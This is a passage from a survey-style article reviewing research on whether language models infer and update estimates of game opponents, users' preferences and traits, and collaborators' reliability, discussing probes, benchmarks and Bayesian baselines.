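That percentage probably overstates how often the model had worked out the answer. There were only five options, the probabilities moved up and down over dozens of sentences, and the model already answered tit-for-tat in about half of these games' rounds before any reasoning. The right answer could therefore have come up briefly without the model settling on it. A more informative measure would be how often the model held the right answer for a long stretch and then gave it up without a good reason.

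Some of the wrong answers were reasonable given the evidence, because the prompt showed only the last ten rounds. Suppose both players defected in all ten. Tit-for-tat, the grim opponent and the one that always defects would all have produced this record. If they were equally likely beforehand, a Bayesian would give each a probability of about one third. Earlier rounds in which the opponent responded to cooperation could have shown which strategy it was using, but the prompt no longer included them.

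The model could get the missing evidence by cooperating once and watching the next round. Tit-for-tat would cooperate in return, while the other two would go on defecting. The model would lose one point by doing this, because it would score 0 instead of 1 in the round where it cooperated alone. But it defected every time, so it couldn't distinguish these opponents from the record of play. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube report that the model nevertheless expressed less confusion in its reasoning as the games went on, whether or not its estimate was right.

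## Estimates of the user in ordinary conversation

In ordinary conversation, a model has to work out what a user wants, thinks or knows from their messages, without the payoff table or list of possible strategies it would have in a game. Much of what looks like adapting to a user doesn't require any estimate of that user, because a model can take the side of whoever is talking to it or assume that the user likes what most people like. An estimate of a person is also harder to check than an estimate of a programmed opponent, so researchers either simulate users whose preferences they have chosen or ask real people about themselves.

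### Learning what a traveller wants

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) simulated travellers for the flight task that Tsvilodub and colleagues later used. For each of four features, a traveller strongly or weakly prefers high or low values, or doesn't care. With five possible attitudes to each feature, there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible travellers, excluding the one who doesn't care about any feature.

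Suppose a traveller chooses a nonstop flight of four and a half hours for $750 over slower flights with stops for $100 and $370. They may want a short flight, dislike stops, or even like expensive flights. If the traveller next pays $80 extra to save 15 minutes on a one-stop flight, a dislike of stops can't explain that choice, but the other two explanations remain. The Bayesian program starts with equal probabilities for all 624 travellers and rules out those who would have chosen differently.

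After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistants on 100 new sets of three flights. The program picked the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B scored 37% both times, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. A 2024 workshop paper on the same task, *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference Over User Preference States?*, had already found that Gemma 2 models didn't improve as they received more information. Asking the models to reason in writing or giving them 30 rounds made no meaningful difference. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often rely on simple assumptions, for example that everyone wants the cheapest option.

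Some models failed to learn, but Llama 3 70B improved from 45% to 58%, while human participants went from 39% to 47%. All eight models in the comparison are now well behind the best systems, so the results are weak evidence of what a current assistant would do.

The researchers then fine-tuned three of the smaller models. Some copies learned from the travellers' true choices and others from the Bayesian program's guesses, which better reflect what the evidence supports at each point. Qiu and colleagues call the second method Bayesian teaching. The table gives accuracy for Gemma 2 9B, including on two tasks that were not part of its training:

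| Version | Flights, round 1 | Flights, round 5 | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37% | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Trained on true choices | 50% | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Trained on the program's guesses | 57% | 76% | 66% | 73% |

The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task. Web shopping differs more because it uses descriptions of real products, and a shopper might want, for example, a machine-washable shirt in a certain size. An exact Bayesian program for such preferences would be hard to write, so it is useful that training on flights helped with shopping too. The advantage over training on true choices was smaller for shopping, and only 3 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 7B. In all of these tasks, though, the user repeatedly picks one item from a short list and tells the assistant which one, whereas a user in ordinary conversation may only hint at a preference.

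Qiu and colleagues also tested the models on choices made by 500 people. The original models did well from the start, but only the trained ones improved over the rounds. The researchers attribute the good start to people's predictable tastes, such as preferring cheap flights. A model with a good prior can therefore give someone good recommendations without learning anything about that person. With these users, the models trained on the program's guesses did better than the program, probably because people's choices didn't always match their stated preferences, and exact inference from such choices can go wrong.

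The models could also report more about the simulated travellers than they used in their recommendations. The researchers asked the models questions such as how much a traveller cared about price on a scale from 1 to 5. Recommendations calculated from the answers were generally better than the ones the models gave directly.

### Predicting a person's views

*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) studied opinions instead of purchases. A chatbot interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning, and they also filled in questionnaires. Models then had to infer from the interview what a person currently thought, such as whether more reliable technology would make that person more favourable to cameras. They also had to predict how the person's opinion would respond to a change, such as a rule that footage is kept for only two days.

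The second task is about how a person's views would change, not whether the model revises its own estimate of that person. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues varied the number of the person's interview answers in the context. Accuracy on present views was 71.1% with five answers and 5.2 points higher with the full interview, but the confidence intervals were wide and no single comparison remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy on predicted changes started at 66.2% and never moved by more than a point.

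The extra answers may have contained little information about how the person would respond. When Li and colleagues asked some participants the same questions again two weeks later, about 86% of their answers on the second task matched their earlier ones. The answers were therefore fairly stable, but that doesn't measure how well anyone could predict them from an interview.

The models also tended to predict that people wouldn't change their minds. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right only 49% of the time about whether an opinion would change, but 89% of the time about the direction of a change. It seems to have been reasonably good at predicting what would persuade each person but poor at predicting how much it would take.

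GPT-4o inferred people's current views with 58.5% accuracy from their demographic background alone. Adding a person's interview answers on the same topic raised accuracy to 74.7%, but adding their answers on a different topic left it at 58.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that the models match statements within a topic and don't build a consistent picture of the person. This is plausible, but someone's opinion of cameras may reveal little about their opinion of zoning, in which case even an ideal reader would gain little from the interview on the other topic.

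### Probes for age, gender, education and class

Behaviour alone can't settle whether a model forms an estimate of its user, so researchers have also looked at activations. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, now a very old model. One set of probes was 94% to 98% accurate when the researchers prompted the model to describe the user. A second set, applied at the end of the user's message and used for steering, was 91% to 96% accurate. The researchers took this as evidence that Llama has an internal model of its user, and built a dashboard that shows the estimates during a chat.

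One of the researchers, Viégas (2024), described in a talk how something in a system seemed to flip when the user mentioned a dress, and asked whether the system had an internal model of the user's gender. The activations might instead encode only that someone mentioned a dress. Since dresses come up more often in conversations with women, a probe could predict gender from this even if the model inferred nothing about the user.

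Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to separate these possibilities. A probe's score needs two reference points. The floor is the best score obtainable from a restricted set of simple inputs, such as word counts. The ceiling is the best score obtainable from everything the model has read. The difference between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

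Suppose a probe identifies which of two age groups a user belongs to with an accuracy of 0.90. In one collection of conversations, word counts alone give an accuracy of 0.85 and the ceiling is 0.95, so the probe recovers 0.05 of the 0.10 headroom, or half. In another collection, the ceiling is the same but word counts give only 0.50, which is chance. The same probe accuracy now recovers 0.40 of the 0.45 headroom, or 89%, which is much better evidence that the activations contain something beyond the wording.

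Garg computed the floor for the user traits from counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters in the original conversations. The results were as follows:

| Trait | Chance | Floor from wording | Probe, model asked about user | Probe, end of user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
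| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

All the probes that read the model after it was asked about the user score within the floor's margin of error, and all those applied at the end of the user's message score below the floor. The floor plays the same role as the predictor that Sobotka and colleagues trained on the raw record of moves. Garg set the ceiling to 1, which is only 0.02 to 0.08 above the floor. For age, one extra percentage point of probe accuracy would change the share recovered by about half, so the raw scores are better for comparison.

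The wording revealed so much because the users were simulated. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had played users with a given trait and written messages that made the trait clear. When Garg trained the word-count classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, depending on the trait, so the classifier had partly learned GPT-3.5's writing style.

Garg concludes that these scores can't establish whether the model represents its user. Even a model that had formed a careful estimate of each user's age would have produced these scores, because no probe could do much better than word counts on these conversations. Garg's comparison also doesn't test whether the model uses the information the probes detect.

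A fair test needs conversations in which word counts don't give away the answer. For example, "I am sixty and my student is twenty" contains the same words as "My student is sixty and I am twenty", but the user's age differs. Garg's method can also support a claim about what a model represents. A probe for truth trained on comparisons of numbers was 97% accurate on translations between Spanish and English, while a classifier that used only the wording did no better than chance.

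### Writing an opinion of the user into the model

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) partly address this problem in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They use real conversations as well as prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, and test whether the information they extract changes the model's conclusions about the user.

Their method uses two copies of the same model and leaves the weights of both unchanged. One copy, the teacher, reads a conversation. The other, the student, sees only a multiple-choice question about the user, such as whether their income is low, middle or high. A matrix A compresses the teacher's activations at the last token from 4,096 numbers to 128, and a matrix B adds the result to the student's activations:

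v = A × h(teacher)

h′(student) = h(student) + B × v

The researchers also ask the original model the question with the whole conversation in its context and record the probability it gives to each answer. They then train A and B until the student gives similar probabilities. The student doesn't receive the conversation, so all its information about this user must come from the 128 numbers in v. The training target is the original model's estimate of the user, which may be wrong, so the method needs no information about who the user really was.

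Holmov and colleagues tested the vector on 86 pairs of values across 13 traits. For each pair, they averaged v over the conversations where the model gave one answer about the user, such as "male", and over those where it gave the other, such as "female". They then added the difference between the averages to the activations through B and checked whether the model's answer changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the answer flipped in 78% of cases, compared with 21% when they steered with the same kind of difference in the raw activations and 13% when they added a random vector.

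The comparison favours the compressed vector, because A and B were trained to change answers to these questions, while the raw activations were not. The advantage was also smaller in the other two models, at 23 points for OLMo-3-7B and 13 points for Qwen3-8B. Still, the result shows more than an ordinary probe can, because the vector affects the model's conclusions. In some examples it also changed a film recommendation or the main character of a story.

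Steering one trait in Llama also flipped 37% of the answers about other traits. Some of these changes could be reasonable, since learning that a user lives on a different continent should probably change a guess about their income. But four of the traits, including trust in AI and whether the user means well, had almost the same direction in the activations, so the model may have something closer to a general good or bad impression of the user than four separate estimates. Shifting the model's view of the user's intentions also affected how often it refused requests.

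The method doesn't fully answer Garg's objection. The 128 numbers could encode a summary of the conversation's content, including the mention of a dress, and the student could then infer the user's gender only when asked. The researchers used random vectors as the lower baseline for reading traits from v, but a baseline of word counts would be harder to beat.

Evidence suggests that conversations with obvious clues about the user are a poor substitute for natural ones. In Llama, probes trained on prompts that began with a statement or stereotype about the user scored 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.43 on natural conversations, using a measure that averages performance over the possible answers. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.70 on both. The correct answers were not quite comparable, because those for natural conversations were the model's own opinions.

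The vectors for different users were also very similar. On average, all three models represented the user as male, European, middle-income, apolitical and well-meaning, but only the last estimate was confident. This average resembles a prior and probably reflects the people in the data. A model that kept this estimate throughout every conversation would often be right without having learned anything from the conversation.

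### A fixed trait and a changing estimate

A user's age stays the same during a conversation, but an estimate of it should change as the user reveals more. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) models the user as having a fixed, hidden type. The assistant assigns a probability to each possible type and should update these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every message.

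A probe that identifies a user's age at the end of a conversation can't show that the model updated its estimate in response to evidence along the way. To test that, researchers have to read the estimate after each message and compare the changes with the evidence.

Some things about a user change, which makes the right update harder to define. A user who normally wants short answers may ask for a long one before an exam. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes a system that keeps its lasting estimate of the user separate from what the latest message suggests. The system changes the lasting estimate only after assessing whether the message is relevant, clear and consistent with it. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) studied users who change what they are asking for. Accuracy fell when the request changed, but not when the researchers added turns without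 changing it. Fewer than 50 steps of training raised a small model's accuracy on conversations with changing requests from 64% to 76%, so the difficulty may partly come from a lack of training on them.

The dashboard's estimate of a supposedly fixed trait can change quickly. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *black box* (2025), a message as simple as "Hi, how are you?" might shift the user's estimated age from child to adolescent or adult, and mentioning a transistor radio might shift it to older adult. Large changes are reasonable at the beginning, when there is little evidence, but a greeting provides almost no information about age.

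*Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, an online post about Llama-3.2 3B, tested what happens when a different person takes over a conversation. When the switch was announced in the conversation, a probe's reading moved to the new user's age group at once. Without an announcement, the reading usually took about one turn to move.

Whether a model that changes its estimate of the user in one turn is updating too fast depends on how much the new message reveals. Suppose the model is almost certain that it is talking to a child, and there is a 5% chance before each message that an adult takes over. The new message would have to be 19 times as likely from an adult as from a child to make the two users equally probable. A remark about a mortgage might be enough, but slightly longer sentences would not. A probe that responded only to the wording of the latest message would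 also switch in one turn, so a good test would vary the strength of the evidence.

*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) studied transcripts of conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. The researchers had Llama-3.2-3B process the transcripts and applied probes to its activations after every turn. One set of probes estimated the listener's personality, which the listener had described in a questionnaire. Estimates of a stable trait should generally become more accurate as a conversation goes on. GPT-4.1 Nano's estimates did so when the researchers asked for them directly, but the probes gave mixed results. In one conversation, the probe's estimate of the listener's agreeableness dropped sharply when the listener asked a clarifying question.

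Another probe estimated whether the listener would donate. It was most accurate around the middle of the conversation, when people usually announced their decision, and less accurate after that. In one case, the estimated chance of persuasion fell when the listener refused and rose again when the conversation ended with "Have a nice day!" Additional evidence can't make an ideal forecaster less accurate on average, so some of the later text must have caused errors in the probe or the model. Asking Llama directly produced nearly the same pattern, which suggests that the probe wasn't the only source of the errors.

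Changes in a probe's accuracy can be misleading too, because the ceiling rises as a user reveals more. Suppose a trait has two equally common values and the wording doesn't help distinguish them, so the floor stays at 0.50. If the ceiling is 0.60 after one message and the probe scores 0.58, it recovers 80% of the headroom. If the ceiling is 0.95 after ten messages and the probe scores 0.80, it recovers 67%. The score has risen, but the estimate uses a smaller share of the available evidence. Garg studied small transformers that combined the results of several studies, and found that a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data became noisier. The ceiling fell as well, and the share of the headroom recovered hardly changed.

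The flight task avoids most of these problems because the traveller's preferences never change and a program can compute the correct belief after every round. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained probes to recover the program's beliefs after rounds 4 and 5, and measured the error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from those beliefs. After round 4, the error was 0.25 for the copy of Gemma trained on the program's guesses and 0.40 for the copy trained on true choices. A probe that gave all values equal probability would have an error between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature. Probes on the original Gemma did about as badly, although it had read the same text, so the probes on the trained copies were probably not just picking up the wording.

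They also tried to read the update itself, by subtracting the model's activations after the traveller's feedback in round 3 from those after the feedback in round 4 and using the difference to predict how the program's beliefs had changed. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.59 for the copy trained on the program's guesses and 0.53 for the one trained on true choices. The next three flights had not yet appeared in the text, and the probes couldn't read the model's next recommendation, so they weren't just detecting the choice it was about to make.

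A correlation of 0.59 leaves about two-thirds of the variation in the updates unexplained, and it doesn't measure whether the updates were the right size. The decoded beliefs were also too certain when the simulated travellers made some of their choices at random. With three random choices, the error rose to 0.58, but making the beliefs less extreme reduced it to 0.06. Tsvilodub and colleagues suspect the overconfidence came from the probes, which they had trained only on travellers who chose consistently.

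## Learning from experience how reliable a partner is

A partner's reliability is easier to study than a user's age or tastes. The experimenter can set how often the partner is right and work out what estimate of its reliability the record supports. A change in the assistant's estimate should also show up in its behaviour, because it has less reason to check the work of a partner it considers reliable.

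### Paying to check a teammate

In Chen's escape game, each of four agents holds one arithmetic puzzle, and the four answers form a password. An agent knows the answer only to its own puzzle. For the others, it sees which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round it can pass, submit a password, or pay one of its four coins to see another puzzle and solve it. A correct password frees the surviving agents, and a wrong one kills the agent that submitted it. If nobody submits a password, one agent dies at random, so spending too many rounds checking puzzles is also dangerous. An agent that escapes scores the number of coins it has left.

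Three of the agents are copies of the model under test. The fourth, D, follows a script that determines which games it answers correctly. The others never see D's mistakes directly, but they can infer one when somebody checks D's puzzle and gets a different answer, or when an agent submits a password and dies.

In the memoryless baseline, the agents start each game without their usual written summary of earlier games. Each model needs its own baseline because models differ in how often they check strangers, from 1.9 times per game for GPT-5.4 mini to 6.2 times for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chen treats checking less than the baseline as trust, and makes no claim about what the models represent internally.

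When D was always right, four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. The table shows the average number of checks per game, first of D's puzzle and then of the other three. The split is approximate because it is each model's average number of checks multiplied by the average share aimed at D. All figures exclude games in which D was wrong.

| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in first game |
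|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.2 + 3.7 | 0.2 + 1.2 | 0.5 + 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.3 + 4.0 | 0.5 + 1.7 | 0.5 + 1.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.2 + 2.6 | 0.1 + 0.4 | 0.6 + 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.1 + 2.6 | 0.0 + 0.6 | 0.8 + 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.3 + 1.7 | 0.1 + 1.1 | 0.5 + 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.6 + 4.6 | 1.4 + 4.3 | 1.1 + 4.0 |

Most of the drop in checking came from fewer checks of the other three agents, whose reliability Chen didn't manipulate. Without memory, every model starts with the first two puzzles and reaches D's only in later rounds, so a team that escapes quickly will rarely check D, whatever it thinks of D. One Opus agent explained its behaviour by saying that earlier games had shown "a perfectly reliable coordination pattern". The drop is good evidence that the record of earlier games matters, but it may reflect an opinion about the whole team rather than a separate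 estimate of D's reliability.

### After a failure

A single wrong answer from D in the first game changed whom some models checked. GPT-5.1 almost never checked a reliable D, but after the error it aimed nearly half its checks at D. According to Chen, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrate on the partner that made the error, while the two Claude models re-check the whole team.

This grouping compares each model with its memoryless baseline. The groups are less distinct if we instead compare each model with itself playing alongside a reliable D. After D's early failure, Opus checked D about three times as often and the other agents about a third more often, though slightly more than half of the extra checks went to the other agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly tripled its checks of the agents that hadn't failed. Sonnet checked almost the same amount with and without the early failure.

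Re-checking everyone can also be the right response, because when an agent dies after submitting a password, the survivors learn that at least one answer was wrong, but not whose. A disagreement over D's puzzle is much more specific evidence against D. Chen's averages combine games in which agents discovered the failure in these different ways, so we can't use them to determine whether each model suspected the right agents.

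Trust recovered more slowly than it had first formed. Models checked a D with a clean record less within a few games, but their checking fell only gradually if the D had started with a failure. For most models, checking was still above the low level when the run ended after eleven games. Some lasting difference is reasonable. Starting from a uniform prior, ten right answers give an estimate of 0.92, or 0.85 if they follow one wrong answer.

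Chen also varied the spacing of two failures. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D, and Opus aimed 53%. When D failed in games 1 and 5, Sonnet's share was 24%, about the same as after a single failure, and Opus's was 37%. The total number of checks hardly differed, so the spacing mainly affected whom these models checked. Chen suggests that two failures in a row become a simple story in the running summary. But reacting more strongly to them can be consistent with Bayes' rule if a partner's reliability can change. The comparison is slightly uneven because the averages for the spread-out failures include games before the second failure.

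Models responded differently to a partner that started well. In one schedule, D was right three times and then failed twice. In the last three games, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at D, compared with 55% when the two failures had come at the start. GPT-5.1 aimed a larger share at D after the later failures (92%) than after the early ones (82%).

These results come from only five runs per model with a reliable D and ten for each failure schedule. Chen doesn't claim that the differences between models are statistically reliable, and makes conflicting statements about whether GPT-5.4 mini's small drop in checking is significant. The memoryless baseline removes the whole summary, including both the counts of D's right and wrong answers and any verdict the model has written down, such as "no need to check D", so it can't show which of these the model was using.

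Scores are even harder to interpret. GPT-5.1 earned the most coins under every schedule and Gemini 2.5 Flash the fewest, but 99% of the deaths among Flash's agents came from rounds in which nobody submitted a password. Flash might have had a good opinion of its teammates and not acted on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.1 when D was reliable (3.79 coins to 3.80), but dropped to 1.92 after two early failures, below Sonnet's 2.71.

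### From the record to the best action

Nobody has calculated how much checking would be ideal in Chen's game. Chu and Huang designed their benchmark so that a program can make this calculation. Its 324 scenarios cover 23 kinds of collaboration, and in each one the model makes three decisions in a row. The rules state how likely the partner is to succeed in each hidden state, how that state can change, and what every action and error costs. The expected cost of an action a after a history h is

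Q(h, a) = E[c | h, a] + Σₒ P(o | h, a) × V(h, a, o)

Here c is the immediate cost, o is the feedback from the action, and V is the lowest expected cost of the remaining decisions. The best action has the lowest Q.

In one scenario, a partner does a job of type X, then one of type Y, then another of type X. For each type, the partner is in a good state with probability 0.7 and otherwise in a bad state. It succeeds 90% of the time in the good state and 30% of the time in the bad state. If the first job succeeds, the probability of the good state for X rises to 0.875. A software change then gives the state for X a 40% chance of being redrawn, with both states equally likely, which lowers the probability to 0.725. The last job therefore has a 0.735 probability of success. Failure on that job costs 12, so the expected loss from relying on the partner is 3.18. A backup costs 3.5, so the model should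 rely on the partner. If the first job fails, the expected loss is 5.88, and the model should pay for the backup.

Chu and Huang also wrote 36 pairs of histories that differ in a single piece of evidence. In 31 pairs the best action changes, and in five it stays the same. For example, the result of the Y job shouldn't affect the last decision, because the states for X and Y are independent. Five of the seven models chose correctly in all five stable pairs and the other two in four, so irrelevant evidence mostly didn't change the models' choices.

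| Model | Best action at all three steps | Best action in both histories | Unneeded checks bought, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 100% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 97.2% | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 94.4% | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 80.6% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 86.1% | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 83.3% | 21 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 80.6% | 14 |

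Each model went through each scenario once. If the scoring program couldn't read an answer, the scenario ended and the answer counted as an error. This lowers the scores of DeepSeek and Qwen in particular.

In one pair of cases, Gemini and Sonnet responded to evidence in the right direction but bought too much protection both times. A partner works under a default contract, and the model learns whether the work passed a quality check. After a pass, the model should keep the default contract. After a failure, it should pay more for a performance contract, which can encourage extra effort. Gemini and Sonnet instead chose the performance contract after a pass and an even more protective guaranteed contract after a failure.

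Several mistakes could produce this pattern. The models may have underestimated the partner's reliability throughout, estimated it well but given too much weight to the consequences of a failure, or favored guaranteed outcomes. A researcher who recorded only whether the choice changed would count all of these as successes.

### Checks that can't change a decision

A check is worth buying only if its result might lead to a better choice. In the example with the software change, a model that didn't know the result of the first job would buy the backup for the last one, at a cost of 3.50. Knowing the result lowers the expected cost to 3.27, since the model can then rely on the partner after a success. The information is worth 0.23, so the model shouldn't pay 0.30 for it. If the backup cost only 2, the model would still learn something about the partner from the result, but the information would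 be worth nothing because the backup would be the better choice either way.

Chu and Huang tested this in 74 scenarios where the model could pay to check one of two partners before starting work. The check wasn't worth its price in 32 scenarios, but six of the seven models bought checks in some of these anyway. Of the 108 unneeded checks, 61 could not have reduced later costs. In another case, six models paid 0.30 for a check that saved an average of 0.046.

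The models did choose sensibly which partner to check. In these scenarios one partner might later be replaced, and 107 of the 108 unneeded checks were of the partner who would stay. Information about that partner would remain useful for longer. But the models bought information without comparing its value with its price. They less often skipped checks that were worth buying, although Haiku skipped 8 of 42.

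Ordinary work can also reveal how reliable a partner is. In one scenario, two advisers each recommend a shipping route. Reserving both routes has an expected immediate cost of 1.837, slightly less than the 1.860 for reserving only one adviser's route. But a model that reserves both learns only that at least one route worked, not which one. Over all three steps, relying on one adviser costs 8.68 and reserving both costs 9.28. In 15 scenarios of this kind, the model had to accept a higher cost at first to learn more. Sol chose correctly in all 15, Sonnet in one and Haiku in none.

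Seven of these tasks had a second version in which the model could buy an explicit audit. Sonnet bought it every time, but it never arranged the work in a way that would give it similar information. The number of checks is therefore a rather poor measure of how well a model handles evidence about its partner, since a model may check too much in one situation and overlook cheaper evidence in another.

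### Giving the model the correct probabilities

If bad choices came from bad estimates, supplying the correct estimate should prevent them. Chu and Huang repeated 24 of the scenarios and told the models the exact probability of each hidden state, given the evidence so far. They then compared decisions that followed identical histories.

GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones. Haiku corrected six errors and made five new ones. Sol went from 24 perfect scenarios to 23. Qwen seemed to gain most, from 12 to 20, but much of this came from giving answers that the program could read. Among the 39 pairs of decisions where both answers were readable, Qwen improved two and worsened none.

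Estimation errors were therefore probably not the main problem in these scenarios, and the models still had to work out what each action would cost. The evidence is thin, though, because there were few errors to correct and a model might have changed some of its answers if merely asked again. The original prompts also already stated how often each kind of partner succeeds. Real partners come without such a description, so estimation could be a much larger source of error in practice.

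### Picking out the most reliable of several partners

An assistant often doesn't find out whether a partner's earlier answers were right. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) studied this situation by showing a model five earlier questions and four other agents' answers to them, without marking which answers were correct. The model had to work out some of the answers itself to judge the agents. It then received a new question and the same agents' answers to it.

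In the version the researchers analysed most closely, one agent was always right and the other three were always wrong. When the history contained general-knowledge questions, five models named the reliable agent 87% to 99% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. With graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash named it 85% to 93% of the time. Two small Qwen 3 models named it only 40% and 53% of the time, even after training that rewarded them for naming the right agent.

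This kind of reliability is easy to detect, because a model that can confidently solve just one of the five earlier questions can identify the agent that is always right. We can't tell from this result whether the same models could distinguish an agent that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time, which would require combining evidence from many answers.

To test whether models use the history, Zhou and colleagues made the reliable agent answer the new question wrongly and an unreliable agent answer it correctly. A model that relies on the history should do worse. They first tested two small models that they had trained to answer from a single prompt containing the history and the new question. There were only two other agents. When these agents explained their reasoning, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% in mathematics and rose slightly in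 programming. The model apparently evaluated the new answers on their merits and made little use of who had given them.

Rewarding this model for naming the reliable agent made its answers worse. It had learned to use the new answers, which correlated with the record during training, to guess which agent was reliable.

The researchers therefore split the task in two. In the first step, the model sees only the history and writes an assessment of the agents. In the second, it sees the assessment and the new question, but not the history. Reversing the agents' reliability then mattered much more. On general-knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 97.8% to 66.7% and GPT-5-mini from 87.8% to 78.9%, so both models were using their assessments. The record had given them good reason to trust an agent that then made its first mistake, so the lower scores don't mean that they judged badly.

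A model can still rely too heavily on its assessment of a partner. When all four agents were wrong, Gemini 3 Flash answered 72.5% of the science questions correctly if it knew nothing about the agents' history, but only 35.0% if it had first named the most trustworthy agent. Its accuracy rose to 55.0% when it was also given the answer it had reached independently. An agent that has answered five out of five questions correctly has an estimated reliability of 0.86, so a model whose confidence in a different answer is well above 0.86 should usually keep that answer. The test had only 40 science questions, so each one accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

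Zhou and colleagues didn't run the reversal test on the larger models with everything in one prompt, so we don't know whether those models would use the record without the separate first step. This matters for long conversations, where the history and the current question are normally in the same prompt.

### Whether a record carries over to other subjects

A partner who is good at arithmetic may be bad at translation, so an assistant also has to decide which subjects a partner's track record applies to. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested this in an invented village where two men forecast the state of the river each week. The prompt lists twenty weeks of forecasts and results, in which one man was right 18 times and the other 10. One of them then makes a claim, and the model rates from 0 to 100 how likely it is to be true. Guan measured how much higher the rating was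 when the claim came from the better forecaster.

For a new river forecast, this difference should be roughly 36 points. With a uniform prior, the two men's estimated reliabilities are 19/22 and 11/22, or 0.86 and 0.50. If the forecast was as likely to be true as false before either man spoke, the ratings should be 86 and 50.

| Model | New forecasts | Other facts about the river | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
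|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 25.1 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 24.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 18.8 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 23.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | −1.4 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

All six models used the record to judge new forecasts. Five also used it for questions about natural causes, such as whether a summer fever starts in the goat pens. GPT-5 and DeepSeek gave the record about as much weight on these questions as on the river, which seems high, since forecasting a river requires little knowledge of disease. That weight might be reasonable if the record shows that the partner is generally careful. The sixth, Llama, used the record only for new forecasts and ignored it even for other facts about the same river. So a model can track a partner's accuracy without generalising from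 it. We can't say which model generalised correctly, because the story never reveals the true causes.

The record had little effect on how models rated claims about spiritual causes, such as a fever sent by the spirits of a burial ground. Models rated such claims between 0 and 7 when nobody endorsed them, which left some room to rise. If the record applied in full, the better forecaster's endorsement would multiply the odds by 0.86/0.14, or about 6, and move a claim from 5% to 25%. The differences were at most six points, which suggests that most models did not apply the record to claims about spirits.

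Guan checked this by telling the models that they had lived all their lives in a village where everyone knows that spirits exist. Ratings for unendorsed spiritual claims rose to between 26 and 63. Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5 still gave the record much more weight for natural causes than for spiritual ones. Qwen now gave it about equal weight for both, so its earlier result probably came from the low starting point. This version used eight pairs of claims, and most models gave only one answer per prompt.

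The models also took account of how the better forecaster explained his success. When he said that he read a marked post in the water, Sonnet trusted him on natural causes 22.9 points more than the man who was right half the time. When he said that a river spirit told him what would happen, the gap was 7.9 points. GPT-5's gap went from 11.5 to −4.7, which means that it trusted him slightly less than the other man. The twenty weeks of results were the same in both cases, so these models weren't just counting right answers. For Haiku and Qwen, a claim to have an "intuitive sense" of the river reduced the gap about as much as the claim about the spirit, so they may discount any method that nobody can check.

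### When a longer record makes things worse

The river forecasters' results didn't depend on what the model did. If a partner responds to the model, the record also contains the effects of the model's own choices. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had copies of the same model play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or take advantage of the others. Matches lasted up to 500 rounds, and the researchers varied how many previous rounds the players could see, from none to 80.

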